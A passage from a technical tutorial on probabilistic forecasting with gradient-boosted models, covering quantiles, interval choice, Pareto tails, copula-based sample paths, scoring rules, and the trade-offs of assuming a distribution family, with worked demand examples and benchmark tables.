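where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The solution must lie between the 95% quantiles of the two parts, 111.7 and 151.7. At the midpoint, 131.7, the left side is only 0.90, so the solution lies in the upper half. Twelve such halvings locate it to within 0.01, at 140.1. Taking the weighted average of the two parts' quantiles would give 119.7, which is only the 82% quantile of the mixture.

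Some forecasters train on the logarithm of demand to reduce skew. Exponentiating a quantile of log demand gives the same quantile of demand, because log Y is at most log q exactly when Y is at most q. Exponentiating the mean of log demand does not give the mean of demand. For example, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a mean of 4.586 and a standard deviation of 0.198 on the log scale. Exponentiating 4.586 gives the median, 98.1, while the mean is exp(4.586 + ½ × 0.198²) = 100. At a log standard deviation of 1, the mean is 65% above the median. StatMixedML defines its log-normal parameters on the log scale, so a forecaster who reads them as the mean and standard deviation of demand will be badly wrong.

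### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

The central intervals used so far are equal-tailed, meaning they leave the same probability in each tail. On a skewed distribution, a shorter interval can have the same coverage. For example, if demand for a slow-moving product has an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 5.1 to 299.6. The density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 230.3, which is 22% narrower.

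When the skew is mild, the equal-tailed and shortest intervals have nearly the same width. For the log-normal forecast above, the equal-tailed interval runs from 70.8 to 135.8 (65 units) and the shortest from 67.6 to 131.4 (about 64 units). But the shortest interval leaves 3% of the probability below it and 7% above, so a shop that stocked enough to meet demand at its upper end would run out on 7% of days instead of 5%.

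A parametric model can produce either the equal-tailed 90% interval or the shortest one. To find the shortest, the forecaster varies the lower level between 0 and 10%, keeps the upper level 90 percentage points higher, and takes the narrowest result. Quantile boosting at fixed levels of 5% and 95% gives only the equal-tailed interval, because the levels that give the shortest one depend on the shape of each day's distribution.

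The expected interval score is lowest at the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for broad classes of distributions that matter in practice, no score has its lowest expected value at the shortest interval. A forecaster who reports the true shortest interval may therefore score worse than one who reports a different interval. They leave open whether such a score exists for distributions whose density is positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normals. Unlike shortest intervals, equal-tailed intervals also carry over exactly when the target is transformed.

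### Quantiles from samples

Drawing random outcomes from the predicted distribution avoids the algebra but introduces sampling error. The forecaster sorts 1,000 draws and reads off the 950th as the 95% quantile. The share of draws at or below the true 95% quantile has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1000) = 0.0069. Dividing by the density at that quantile, 0.0052, converts this to 1.3 units of demand, so the shop would typically get an estimate between 131.6 and 134.2 instead of 132.9. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

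XGBoostLSS's *Basic Walkthrough* shows this sampling error, because it estimates quantiles from 1,000 samples and also prints the predicted parameters. For one row the predicted mean is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 4.61, so the exact 5% quantile is 2.37. The printed value is 2.81, which is the 6.1% quantile. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is ordinary sampling noise, and the normal quantile formula would have avoided it without sampling. Sampling is more useful for families without a simple inverse. XGBoostLSS's *Gausssian-Mixture Regression (California Housing Data)* computes both samples and quantiles from a predicted mixture.

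1,000 draws are too few for estimates far out in the tail. On average, only one of them exceeds the 99.9% quantile, and 37% of the time none does.

### Probabilities from a grid of quantiles

A quantile model gives points on the distribution function, and the forecaster has to fill in the rest. Suppose quantile boosting at the nine levels 10%, 20% and so on to 90% has learned the quantiles in the demand example exactly, with an 80% quantile of 116.8 and a 90% quantile of 125.6. To find the chance that demand exceeds 120, the forecaster sorts any crossed quantiles and draws a straight line between neighbouring points. Demand of 120 is 36% of the way from 116.8 to 125.6, so its level is 83.6% and the chance of exceeding it is 16.4%, compared with the exact value of 15.9%.

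With a coarse grid of only the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the same calculation is less accurate and gives a 22.6% chance. Straight-line interpolation spreads probability evenly between adjacent quantiles, but the true density falls steadily from 100 to 133, so interpolation puts too much probability near the upper end.

Interpolation can't extend the distribution above the last quantile. The nine quantiles imply a 10% probability that demand exceeds 125.6, but they are equally consistent with a 99% quantile of 126 or 1,000. The table shows four ways to continue the distribution, all with the same 90% quantile.

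| Above the 90% level | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Chance of demand above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the last quantile | 125.6 | 125.6 | 125.6 | 0% |
| True normal distribution | 132.9 | 146.5 | 161.8 | 2.3% |
| Exponential tail | 134.4 | 154.9 | 184.1 | 3.2% |
| Heavy tail (shape 0.25) | 136.1 | 168.7 | 245.2 | 4.0% |

The last three rows also have the same 80% quantile, so the forecasts differ only in an assumption that cannot be checked against the grid. *PathFM* (2026) compared constant and exponential tails on quantile forecasts from two large neural forecasting models and found that exponential tails generally scored better.

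The missing tails also distort the mean, which is the integral of the quantile function over all levels. For the exponential product with a mean of 100, the nine quantiles with constant tails give a mean of 91. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn of this bias in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. They advise forecasters who need levels beyond 1% or 99% to retrain at those levels, since extrapolating from a 10%-to-90% grid is less reliable.

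Retraining runs into a shortage of data, however, because extreme levels need large leaves: at least 1,000 rows for the 99.9% quantile.

### Generalized Pareto tails

Extreme value theory supplies a shape for the part of the distribution that the data barely reach. For most common distributions, the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

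P(Y − u > z | Y > u) ≈ (1 + γz/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ sets how heavy the tail is. A negative γ gives a tail with an upper limit, γ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive γ gives a power law, under which very large values are much more likely. If u is the quantile at level τ₀, higher quantiles follow from

F⁻¹(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ) [ ((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1 ].

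The heavy-tailed row of the table uses this formula with u = 116.8, τ₀ = 0.8, σ = 11.6 and γ = 0.25. At the 99% level the bracketed term is 20^0.25 − 1 = 1.115, so the quantile is 116.8 + 46.5 × 1.115 = 168.7.

*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2022) introduces gbex, which uses boosted trees to estimate both tail parameters. It first predicts an 80% quantile for each row with a quantile forest, a random forest adapted to estimate quantiles. For each training row it uses only the trees fitted without that row, because otherwise the forest would partly overfit the large outcomes and understate the excesses. Boosting then fits one sequence of trees to the scale σ and another to the shape γ, minimising the negative log-likelihood of the excesses. This is parametric boosting applied to the top 20% of the data, and its gradients can explode in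 the same way, so gbex limits each leaf value to at most 1 in absolute size. The shape is harder to estimate than the scale, so gbex uses shallower trees for it and, in the paper's experiments, a learning rate 7 to 15 times smaller.

In one simulation, Velthoen and colleagues generated 2,000 observations with 40 inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. They fitted the tail to the top 20%, or 400 observations, and estimated quantiles at levels from 99% to 99.95%. On average, only one observation in 2,000 exceeds the 99.95% quantile. Across 1,000 repetitions, gbex had a much smaller squared error than two kinds of forest that do not extrapolate, and than a Pareto tail with the same parameters for every observation. A tail model built from smooth curves matched gbex's 40-input error only when the simulation had just four inputs.

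They also applied gbex to daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations, using 3,256 days and 16 inputs, most of them summaries of weather-model forecasts. The estimated tail was heavier in summer and autumn. On the wettest day at each of three stations, when between 50 and 67 mm fell, the predicted 99.95% quantile was close to the 75 mm threshold for an orange weather warning. They assessed this model by its fit to the observed excesses, so the evidence that gbex outperforms other methods comes from the simulations, where they knew the true quantiles.

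Pareto tails can also be added to quantile models that don't use trees. Browell and Fasiolo (2021) do this in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* to forecast electricity consumption minus local generation. Letting the tail depend on the inputs gave sharper forecasts than a fixed tail and lowered the total reserve needed to manage a given risk.

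Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, extended the approach to counts. They forecast daily faults up to four days ahead in ten districts of a network covering parts of Scotland, north Wales and north-west England. They use smooth-curve quantile regression to estimate the 5%, 25% and 50% quantiles and one higher quantile, chosen for each district between the 75% and 95% levels, and join these quantiles with straight lines. Above the highest quantile, they use a discrete version of the Pareto distribution, with a scale that depends on the weather and a constant shape.

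Maia and colleagues compared this combination with quantile regression alone and with a single parametric family for all counts, on simulated faults with a heavy tail. The table gives the average error against the true quantile over 1,000 repetitions.

| Level | Average true quantile | Quantiles with Pareto tail | Quantiles alone | Single family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
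| 95% | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 21.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| 99.9% | 38.8 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 25.1 |
| 99.99% | 73.3 | 12.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

The Pareto tail made little difference at 95% but a large one beyond 99%, while the single family was best in the middle of the distribution. The setup gave the combined model an advantage, because the simulated tail was a discrete Pareto distribution and the model was given the point where that tail began.

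For real faults, the network operator needs probabilities more than quantiles. Each district has two thresholds that divide days into green, amber and red, and the distribution function gives the chance of each. The display turns green if the chance of green is above 80% and red if the chance of red is above 20%. The Pareto tail gave better probabilities for these bands than quantile regression alone in most districts, and slightly worse ones in a few. Engineers who used the forecasts from October 2024 reported better preparation for storms and shorter outages.

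### Totals over several days

Suppose the shop orders stock for two days at once, and each day's demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the days are independent, the variances add, so the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √800 = 28.3. Its 95% quantile is 200 + 1.645 × 28.3 = 246.5. Adding the two daily 95% quantiles gives 265.8, which is the 99% quantile of the total. The sum is too high because demand is rarely that high on both days.

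How rarely this happens depends on how demand is correlated across days. The next table assumes that demand is jointly normal and that the correlation between two days shrinks by the same factor with each extra day of separation.

| Correlation between neighbouring days | 95% quantile, two-day total | 95% quantile, seven-day total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 246.5 | 787 |
| 0.5 | 257.0 | 836 |
| 1 | 265.8 | 930 |

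Adding daily quantiles is right only in the last row, where every day moves in perfect step.

Better daily forecasts cannot determine which row applies. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that infinitely many joint distributions share the same daily distributions but give different probabilities for events that span several days. For the two-day order, the same daily forecasts give a 3.9% chance of a total above 250 if the days are independent, 10.6% if they move in perfect step, and zero if a high day always brings an equally low one. A parametric model therefore has the same limitation as a quantile model. The mean total is the exception, because it equals the sum of the daily means however the days are related.

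The simplest way around the problem is to forecast the total directly. If the target in each training row is demand over the next two days, either method learns to forecast that total, and the totals already reflect any dependence between the days. This requires a separate model for every window the shop cares about, and a sales history contains far fewer weekly totals than days unless the weeks overlap.

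### Copulas and simulated paths

A copula is a joint distribution for the quantile levels of several outcomes, separate from each outcome's own distribution. A forecaster can therefore keep the daily forecasts and add dependence between days afterwards. Simulating one possible future with a Gaussian copula takes three steps.

1. Draw one standard normal number per day, with the chosen correlations between them, for example 1.0 and 0.2.
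2. Convert each number into a level with Φ, which gives 84% and 58%.
3. Read off each day's quantile at its level, which gives demands of 120 and 104.

The result is a sample path. Adding up the days in each of 1,000 paths gives 1,000 possible totals, and the forecaster takes the 95% quantile of those. The days can have distributions from different families, since each day's probability level goes through that day's own inverse distribution function. Quantile forecasts work too, once the forecaster has interpolated between the quantiles and chosen tails.

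*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) generates sample paths from neural networks that output quantiles from 10% to 90%. The method joins the quantiles with straight lines, adds exponential tails, and sets the correlation between days i and j to ρ^|i−j|. It estimates ρ from the correlation between neighbouring values in each series' own history. This can overstate the dependence for a boosted model with good inputs, because only the correlation between forecast errors matters. A series with a strong trend has highly correlated neighbouring values even if the forecast errors are independent. For normal forecasts, a forecaster can measure the error correlation by dividing each error on held-out days by its predicted standard deviation and correlating neighbouring results.

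More elaborate copulas have not clearly outperformed simpler ones. *PathFM* found that two richer dependence models did better than independence but worse than the one-parameter version that Baron and colleagues used. However, the Gaussian copula is known to make extreme values on several days coincide too rarely if the true dependence is strongest in the tails. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student-t copula for such cases.

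The distribution of a total over products also depends on the correlations between them. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) uses one correlation matrix for products and another for time, and multiplies an entry from each. If two products have a correlation of 0.4 on the same day, and each product has a correlation of 0.25 with itself two days later, then one product on Monday and the other on Wednesday have a correlation of 0.1. This keeps the number of correlations small, but real correlations may not follow this pattern.

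Parametric boosting can also learn the dependence between products directly. StatMixedML includes a multivariate normal family in which trees predict the covariances as well as the means, so the model could predict a stronger correlation between two products during a promotion. Ten products need 65 parameters, each with its own trees. A simplified covariance of rank two reduces this to 40 parameters.

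### Recursive simulation

The other way to build paths is recursive simulation, which uses a model that predicts one day ahead. The forecaster draws tomorrow's demand from the predicted distribution, writes the draw into the lag column, predicts the distribution for the day after, and draws again. The dependence between days then comes from the model, so if a high draw raises the next day's forecast, the path stays high. März and Kneib cite the ability to generate such possible futures as a reason to model the full distribution.

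A few quantiles cannot replace the draw. Suppose tomorrow's demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the next day's demand has a mean of 100 plus half of tomorrow's deviation from 100, with a standard deviation of 17.3 around that mean. Forecast from today, the second day's demand also has a standard deviation of 20, and the two days have a correlation of 0.5. The correct 95% quantile is therefore 132.9 for the second day and 257.0 for the total. The shop has only the 50% and 95% quantiles for each step.

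- If it writes the median, 100, into the lag column, the 95% quantile for the second day comes out at 128.5, because the calculation ignores the uncertainty about tomorrow.
- If it writes the 95% quantile, 132.9, the result is 144.9, which is the 95% quantile only for futures in which tomorrow's demand is exactly 132.9. The total would then be 277.8.

With a dense grid of quantiles, the forecaster can draw a random quantile level, interpolate to get a value, and proceed as with a parametric model, although each step then also depends on the assumed tails.

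Recursion needs a prediction for every path and every day, so 1,000 paths over a week take 7,000 predictions per product. Errors also build up, because each simulated value becomes an input to the next forecast. In Baron and colleagues' tests on public forecasting datasets, the correlations in copula paths were at least as realistic as those in recursive paths, and the daily forecasts were often more accurate, especially at long horizons. On one collection of daily series, copula paths were 3.7 to 100 times faster to generate. Those tests used neural networks, which can predict many days in one pass. With boosted trees, the copula requires a forecast for each future day, made from older lags, so the daily distributions may be wider.

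## Accuracy gained or lost by assuming a distribution

The shop can fit a normal distribution to demand and calculate the 95% quantile from it, or boost that quantile directly. If demand is normal, the fitted distribution gives a more precise estimate from the same data. If it is not, that estimate stays wrong however much data the shop collects. *Predicting Regression Probability Distributions with Imperfect Data Through Optimal Transformations* (Friedman, 2020) describes the same trade-off for boosted trees: separately boosted quantiles are useful when the assumptions behind a distribution family fail badly, but can be less accurate when they hold. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the size of both the gain in precision and the lasting error.

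### The gain from a correct family

Suppose the shop has n past days with the same inputs, and demand on those days is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The parametric estimate of the p-quantile is the estimated mean plus z times the estimated standard deviation, where z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

The estimated mean has a variance of s²/n. The squared distance of one day's demand from the mean has a variance of 2s⁴, so its average over n days has a variance of 2s⁴/n. Taking the square root, which has a slope of 1/(2s) at s², turns this into a variance of s²/(2n) for the estimated standard deviation. For normal data the two estimates are independent, so the variance of the quantile is

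(1 + z²/2) s²/n.

The direct estimate is the sample quantile. Its variance follows from the same calculation as the sampling error of a quantile read from random draws, with a density of φ(z)/s at the quantile:

p(1 − p) s² / (n φ(z)²).

The table gives both standard errors for 1,000 days and a standard deviation of 20.

| Level | Standard error, fitted normal | Standard error, direct estimate | Data the direct estimate needs for equal precision |
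|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.6 times as much |
| 90% | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.6 times as much |
| 95% | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.9 times as much |
| 99% | 1.22 | 2.36 | 3.8 times as much |

The direct estimate uses only how many days fall on each side of the quantile, and few days lie far out in the tail. The fitted normal uses every day to estimate the tail, through the mean and standard deviation.

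The same ratios apply to estimating the chance that demand exceeds a fixed level. If that chance is 0.5%, counting how often past demand exceeded the level needs 5.5 times as much data as fitting a normal distribution for the same accuracy.

### Why the ratios are only a guide for trees

A boosted forecast is a sum of hundreds of small leaf values, so it is not based on a single fixed group of n similar days. The trees for the mean and the spread can also pool different numbers of days.

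The advantage of a correct family can grow when the mean changes from day to day but the standard deviation s is nearly constant, because the model can learn the spread from its whole history. The error in the standard deviation then almost disappears, and the variance of the parametric quantile falls to about s²/n. To be as accurate, the direct estimate needs 4.5 times as much data at the 95% level and 14 times as much at 99%. Quantile boosting cannot use the whole history to learn the spread in this way, because the trees for each level have to learn the changes in the mean again.

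Overfitting can also reduce the accuracy gained by assuming a distribution. Friedman warns that if the model overfits the location, it will severely underestimate the scale. In a leaf with five days, for example, the average squared distance from the leaf's own mean is, on average, one fifth too small as an estimate of the variance, so a model that fitted those days exactly would estimate a standard deviation about 11% too low. He found that early stopping based on cross-validation worked well against this.

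### Rare wind and rain

In *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, Baggio and Muzy (2026) tested whether assuming a distribution improves forecasts of rare weather events. They compared a classifier, trained only on whether the outcome passed a threshold, with a model that predicts a full distribution and calculates the probability of passing the threshold from it. The classifier's training signal resembles that of the pinball loss, whose gradient also depends only on whether the outcome falls above or below the forecast.

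They first analyzed a simple case where the outcome is a predictable normal signal plus normal noise. If an event has a long-run frequency of p, the full-distribution model's squared error is roughly p times the classifier's, ignoring logarithmic terms. The classifier effectively learns from the pN rows in which the event occurred, while the full-distribution model learns from all N rows. The analysis assumes that the full-distribution model has the correct distribution family and noise level.

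They then trained neural networks to forecast hourly wind speed and rainfall in south-eastern France one to six hours ahead, using about 3.5 million training cases from 2016 to 2018. They assumed a three-parameter distribution from turbulence research for wind and a log-normal distribution with extra zeros for rain. The table shows the log score for the event itself, where lower is better. The last column gives the expected score from always forecasting the event's long-run frequency.

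| Event | Frequency | Hours ahead | Classifier | Full distribution | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | 5% | 1 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.199 |
| Strong wind | 5% | 6 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.199 |
| Strong wind | 0.5% | 1 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Strong wind | 0.5% | 6 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Heavy rain | about 4% | 1 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Heavy rain | about 4% | 6 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.168 |
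| Heavy rain | about 0.4% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Heavy rain | about 0.4% | 6 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

The full distribution scored better than the classifier throughout, and its relative advantage was largest for the rarest events. For the heaviest rain, the classifier was barely better than a constant forecast one hour ahead and apparently worse six hours ahead. The full-distribution approach also needs only one model, whereas the classifier needs a separate one for each threshold.

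The choice of family made little difference for rain. Log-normal and inverse Gaussian distributions gave nearly the same results, and the Weibull was slightly worse. Baggio and Muzy's explanation is that extremes occur when the whole distribution shifts upwards by a predictable amount, so the model mostly needs the right mean and variance. That depends on inputs as informative as theirs, which included high-resolution weather forecasts. Assuming a single family worked much less well on Maia and colleagues' simulated network faults, where the true tail was heavy.

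### The loss from a wrong family

Suppose demand for a slow-moving product follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 units, and therefore a standard deviation of 100 units. With unlimited data, a model that assumes a normal distribution and is trained on the log score will forecast that same mean and standard deviation.

| Level | Quantile of the fitted normal | True quantile | Share of outcomes at or below the fitted quantile |
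|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.645 | 0.051 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 63.2% |
| 90% | 2.282 | 2.303 | 89.8% |
| 95% | 2.645 | 2.996 | 92.9% |
| 99% | 3.326 | 4.605 | 96.4% |

The 90% interval runs from −0.645 to 2.645 and covers 92.9% of outcomes, slightly more than intended. Because demand is never negative, every miss is above the interval, so a shop that stocked to the upper end would run out on 7.1% of days instead of 5%. Demand exceeds the 99% quantile on 3.6% of days instead of 1%.

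The error is even harder to see in other intervals. The 95% interval covers 94.8% of outcomes, but every miss is again above it. Adjusting the interval's width to correct its coverage would leave the misses on one side. A forecaster who checks the two ends separately would find the error immediately.

Even so, the wrong family can be the better choice when data are scarce. For this product, the fitted normal's 95% quantile is 0.35 too low, however many days of data it is fitted to. With n days, the variance of that estimate is about 9.7/n, compared with 19/n for the sample quantile. The normal is therefore closer on average until there are roughly 75 days of history, when its squared bias plus variance equals the variance of the sample quantile. Beyond that, the sample quantile is closer.

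Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, split the error of any model trained on the CRPS into the same two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best forecast the model could produce, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error comes from learning on a finite sample. If the outcomes do not have very heavy tails, their upper bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly as √(K log n / n), where K is the number of fitted parameters and n is the sample size. A more flexible model therefore reduces the approximation error but needs more data to keep the estimation error down.

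### Log score and CRPS when the family is wrong

If the family contains the true distribution, training on either the log score or the CRPS recovers it with enough data, but the log score needs less. In simulations of a joint model of extremes, *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) found the CRPS less efficient than maximum likelihood (training on the log score). For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the large-sample variances of the CRPS estimates from n observations are 1.05s²/n for the mean and 0.62s²/n for the standard deviation, compared with 1.00s²/n and 0.50s²/n for maximum likelihood. The CRPS therefore needs about 16% more data to estimate the 95% quantile with the same precision.

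If the assumed distribution family is wrong, the two scores lead to different forecasts even with unlimited data. The table shows the best normal forecast for the exponential product under each score.

| | Trained on log score | Trained on CRPS | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Expected log score | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
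| Expected CRPS | 0.526 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 92.9% | 88.2% | 90% |
| Days above the 95% quantile | 7.1% | 11.8% | 5% |
| Days above the 99% quantile | 3.6% | 6.9% | 1% |

Training on the CRPS fits the middle of the distribution better and the upper tail worse. It also underestimates the mean by 15%, an error that would carry into every weekly total.

CRPS penalises errors in the tail much less than the log score does. The expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the integral of the squared gap between the forecast and true cumulative distributions. In the upper tail both are close to 1, so the gap is small even when the forecast badly understates the risk. At 3.326, for example, the forecast distribution is at 0.990 and the true one at 0.964, so the squared gap is only 0.0007. The log score penalises the same error heavily because it compares the two densities by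 their ratio.

The log score is sensitive to rare, extreme outcomes, which isn't always an advantage. Suppose ordinary demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but on 1% of days a bulk order adds 200 units. The best-fitting normal distribution under the log score has a standard deviation of 28, and its 90% interval covers 98% of ordinary days. The best fit under the CRPS has a standard deviation of 20.4, and its 90% interval covers 91% of ordinary days, but it gives bulk orders practically no probability. A shop that handles bulk orders separately would prefer the CRPS fit.

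### Choosing a family

The most direct test is to train a model with each candidate family and compare their log scores on held-out data. For the exponential product, the normal's expected log score is 0.42 worse than the exponential's, and the difference on a single day has a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 held-out days, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.1, so the test would almost certainly detect that the normal fits worse. The CRPS is less useful for checking the distribution's shape, because the normal's expected CRPS is only 5% worse.

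Log scores are comparable only when the outcome is on the same scale. Dividing demand by 20 multiplies every density by 20 and lowers the log score by 3.0 without improving the forecast. A continuous family can be compared with a count family by scoring the probability it gives to the range from half a unit below the observed count to half a unit above it.

Testing many families does little harm if the held-out set is large enough. Dombry and Zaoui prove a limit on how much worse the chosen model's expected CRPS can be than the best candidate's. This limit grows with √(log 2M), where M is the number of candidates, and shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out rows. Going from 4 candidates to 40 raises the limit by 45%, and having about twice as many held-out rows would offset the increase.

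Ranking distribution families by their fit to the outcomes alone is only a rough guide to their accuracy after training. In März and Kneib's simulated data, a flexible alternative to the normal distribution fitted the pooled outcomes better, but once the trees were trained, the normal models' quantiles were closer to the true ones.

A histogram of PIT values shows how a family's forecasts are wrong. For the exponential product with its normal forecast, no PIT value falls below 0.16, 23% fall between 0.2 and 0.3, and fewer than 6% fall between 0.8 and 0.9. But the top tenth holds 10.2% of the values, close to the expected 10%, so a histogram with ten bars hides the error at the 99% level, while narrower bars at the two ends reveal it. Counts need an adjustment because F jumps. If a product has Poisson demand with mean 2, every day without sales has a PIT of 0.135, so the forecaster replaces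 that value with a random number between 0 and 0.135.

A flat histogram, like good overall coverage, can hide errors that cancel between busy and quiet days. Friedman therefore divides the validation data into nine groups, by thirds of predicted location and thirds of predicted scale, and compares predicted with observed quantiles in each group. On data about online news articles, a logistic family fitted the logarithm of the number of shares poorly in all nine groups.

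### Mixtures

When no standard family fits, a mixture can combine several simple ones:

f(y | x) = Σ w_k(x) f_k(y | x).

Trees predict the weights w_k as well as the parameters of each component. The softmax function, w_k = exp(η_k) / Σ exp(η_j), makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Mixtures of normal distributions can approximate skewed, heavy-tailed and several-peaked densities, as *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) points out.

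In the earlier rival-shop example, demand followed a mixture of two components with means of 92 and 132. A single normal with the same overall mean and standard deviation puts the 95% quantile at 132.9, but demand exceeds that on 9.4% of days instead of the intended 5%.

Suppose a model predicts that mixture and demand turns out to be 120. The probability that the outcome came from the upper component is 0.70, up from its weight of 0.20. The gradient for the upper component's weight score is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50, so training raises the weight. Training also moves both means towards 120, and each mean's gradient is multiplied by the probability that its component produced the outcome.

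Mixtures are harder to train than single families. If all components start out identical, they receive the same gradients and never separate, so they need different starting values. If a component is centred exactly on one day's demand, the log score can also fall without limit as that component's standard deviation shrinks to zero. Leaf penalties and small steps make this less likely.

Jobst (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, tested a boosted mixture on day-ahead temperature forecasts for 280 German weather stations, with training data from 2015 to 2019 and test data from 2020. The mixture had two normal components, one based on the average and spread of 50 weather model runs and the other on a separate control run. Without boosting, and with only temperature forecasts as inputs, the mixture was slightly better than a single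 normal. When boosting could choose among forecasts of eight weather variables, the mixture also clearly beat the boosted single normal. The model uses linear terms instead of trees, so the result supports the mixture family but not any particular method of growing trees.

### Transforming the outcome

Another approach fits a simple distribution family to a transformed outcome. Friedman's method learns one increasing function g for the whole dataset and uses boosted trees to predict the location and scale of g(y) under a logistic distribution. It chooses g so that, at every value y, the average predicted probability of an outcome at or below y equals the observed share of such outcomes. The algorithm alternates between fitting the trees and updating g, usually for three to five rounds.

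For the exponential product without any inputs, the solution is g(y) = log(eʸ − 1), which turns the exponential distribution into an exactly logistic one. The logistic 99% quantile is 4.595, which converts back to the correct 4.605. On the news data, the learned transformation made the forecasts fit closely in nearly all of the nine groups.

A normalizing flow goes further and lets the transformation depend on the inputs. It converts the outcome y into a standard normal value h(y | x), so that

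F(y | x) = Φ(h(y | x)) and f(y | x) = φ(h(y | x)) · h′(y | x).

For a normal forecast, h is the straight line (y − μ)/s, and for other distributions it is a curve. For the exponential product, h(3.326) should be 1.80, but the straight line gives 2.33.

März and Kneib build this curve in three steps:

1. A shift, a scaling and a sigmoid function squeeze y into the range from 0 to 1.
2. A Bernstein polynomial, a weighted sum of smooth humps, bends the result. Its coefficients must increase from left to right, so the trees predict the gaps between them and a softplus function keeps the gaps positive.
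3. A second shift and scaling match the result to the standard normal.

A polynomial of order M needs M + 4 parameters, each with its own trees. The order controls how flexible the model is. At M = 1 the model reduces to a normal distribution, and at a very high order it would reproduce the training outcomes. Finding the quantiles requires inverting h numerically.

### The 2022 benchmark

März and Kneib compared flows with two normal-family models, NGBoost and PGBM, on the six UCI datasets mentioned earlier. PGBM trains on squared error and estimates the variance from the variation within leaves. For the flows, they chose the order between 3 and 10 that gave the best likelihood. They trained on 90% of the rows and tested on the rest, over five random splits, and estimated the CRPS from 1,000 draws per forecast. The table gives the median CRPS, where lower is better.

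| Dataset | Rows | Normal, LightGBM | Normal, XGBoost | Flow, LightGBM | Flow, XGBoost | NGBoost | PGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 5.71 | 7.31 | 10.7 | 25.1 | 6.11 | 14.9 |
| Boston | 506 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.140 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0017 | 0.0061 |
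| Protein | 45,730 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Average rank | | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Minutes to train, protein | | 0.14 | 1.8 | 26 | 32 | 3.6 | 0.45 |

The normal families ranked best overall, but the flows did best on protein. März and Kneib had expected this because the protein outcomes have two peaks. The better flow lowered the CRPS by 4% on protein and by 14% on kin8nm. On the small yacht and concrete datasets, the flows were much worse than the normal models. These results fit the trade-off between approximation and estimation error, although the flows also used a lower learning rate and none of the models was tuned.

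The 4% gain on protein is close to the 5% loss from using the normal forecast for the exponential product. It is less certain that the two peaks explain the gain. März and Kneib found them in the outcomes pooled across rows, which could have two peaks even if each row's own distribution were normal, provided the inputs separated high values from low ones. PIT histograms for the normal models would have helped settle the question.

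The normalizing flows took about 185 times as long as the fastest normal-distribution model on the protein dataset when both used LightGBM. A flow of order 10 has 14 parameters, while a normal distribution has 2. März and Kneib also suspected that calculating Hessians automatically and transferring data between software libraries added to the run time.

### Flexible distributions since 2022

Later methods are designed to keep the flexibility without growing a separate tree for each parameter. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (July 2026) estimates a dense grid of quantiles and turns it into a density. In each round, the algorithm picks one quantile level at random, fits a single tree to that level's gradient, and uses the tree to update the estimates at all levels. The number of levels is 2√n for n rows, with a minimum of 20, so 1,000 rows give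 63 levels.

The method then sorts the quantiles if any cross, joins them with straight lines and smooths the resulting density with a Laplace kernel, choosing the kernel's width by cross-validated log score. The smoothing also adds exponential tails beyond the outermost quantiles. Because the kernel has the same width for every row, these tails can lengthen on riskier days only through changes in the quantiles.

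On baseball salary data, this approach and XGBoost had similar quantile errors for every grid size tested. In simulations with 100 training rows, it was among the best of four flexible density estimators in all three settings. With many irrelevant inputs, it and another boosting method clearly beat a random forest. When every input had a small effect, it and the forest beat the other two.

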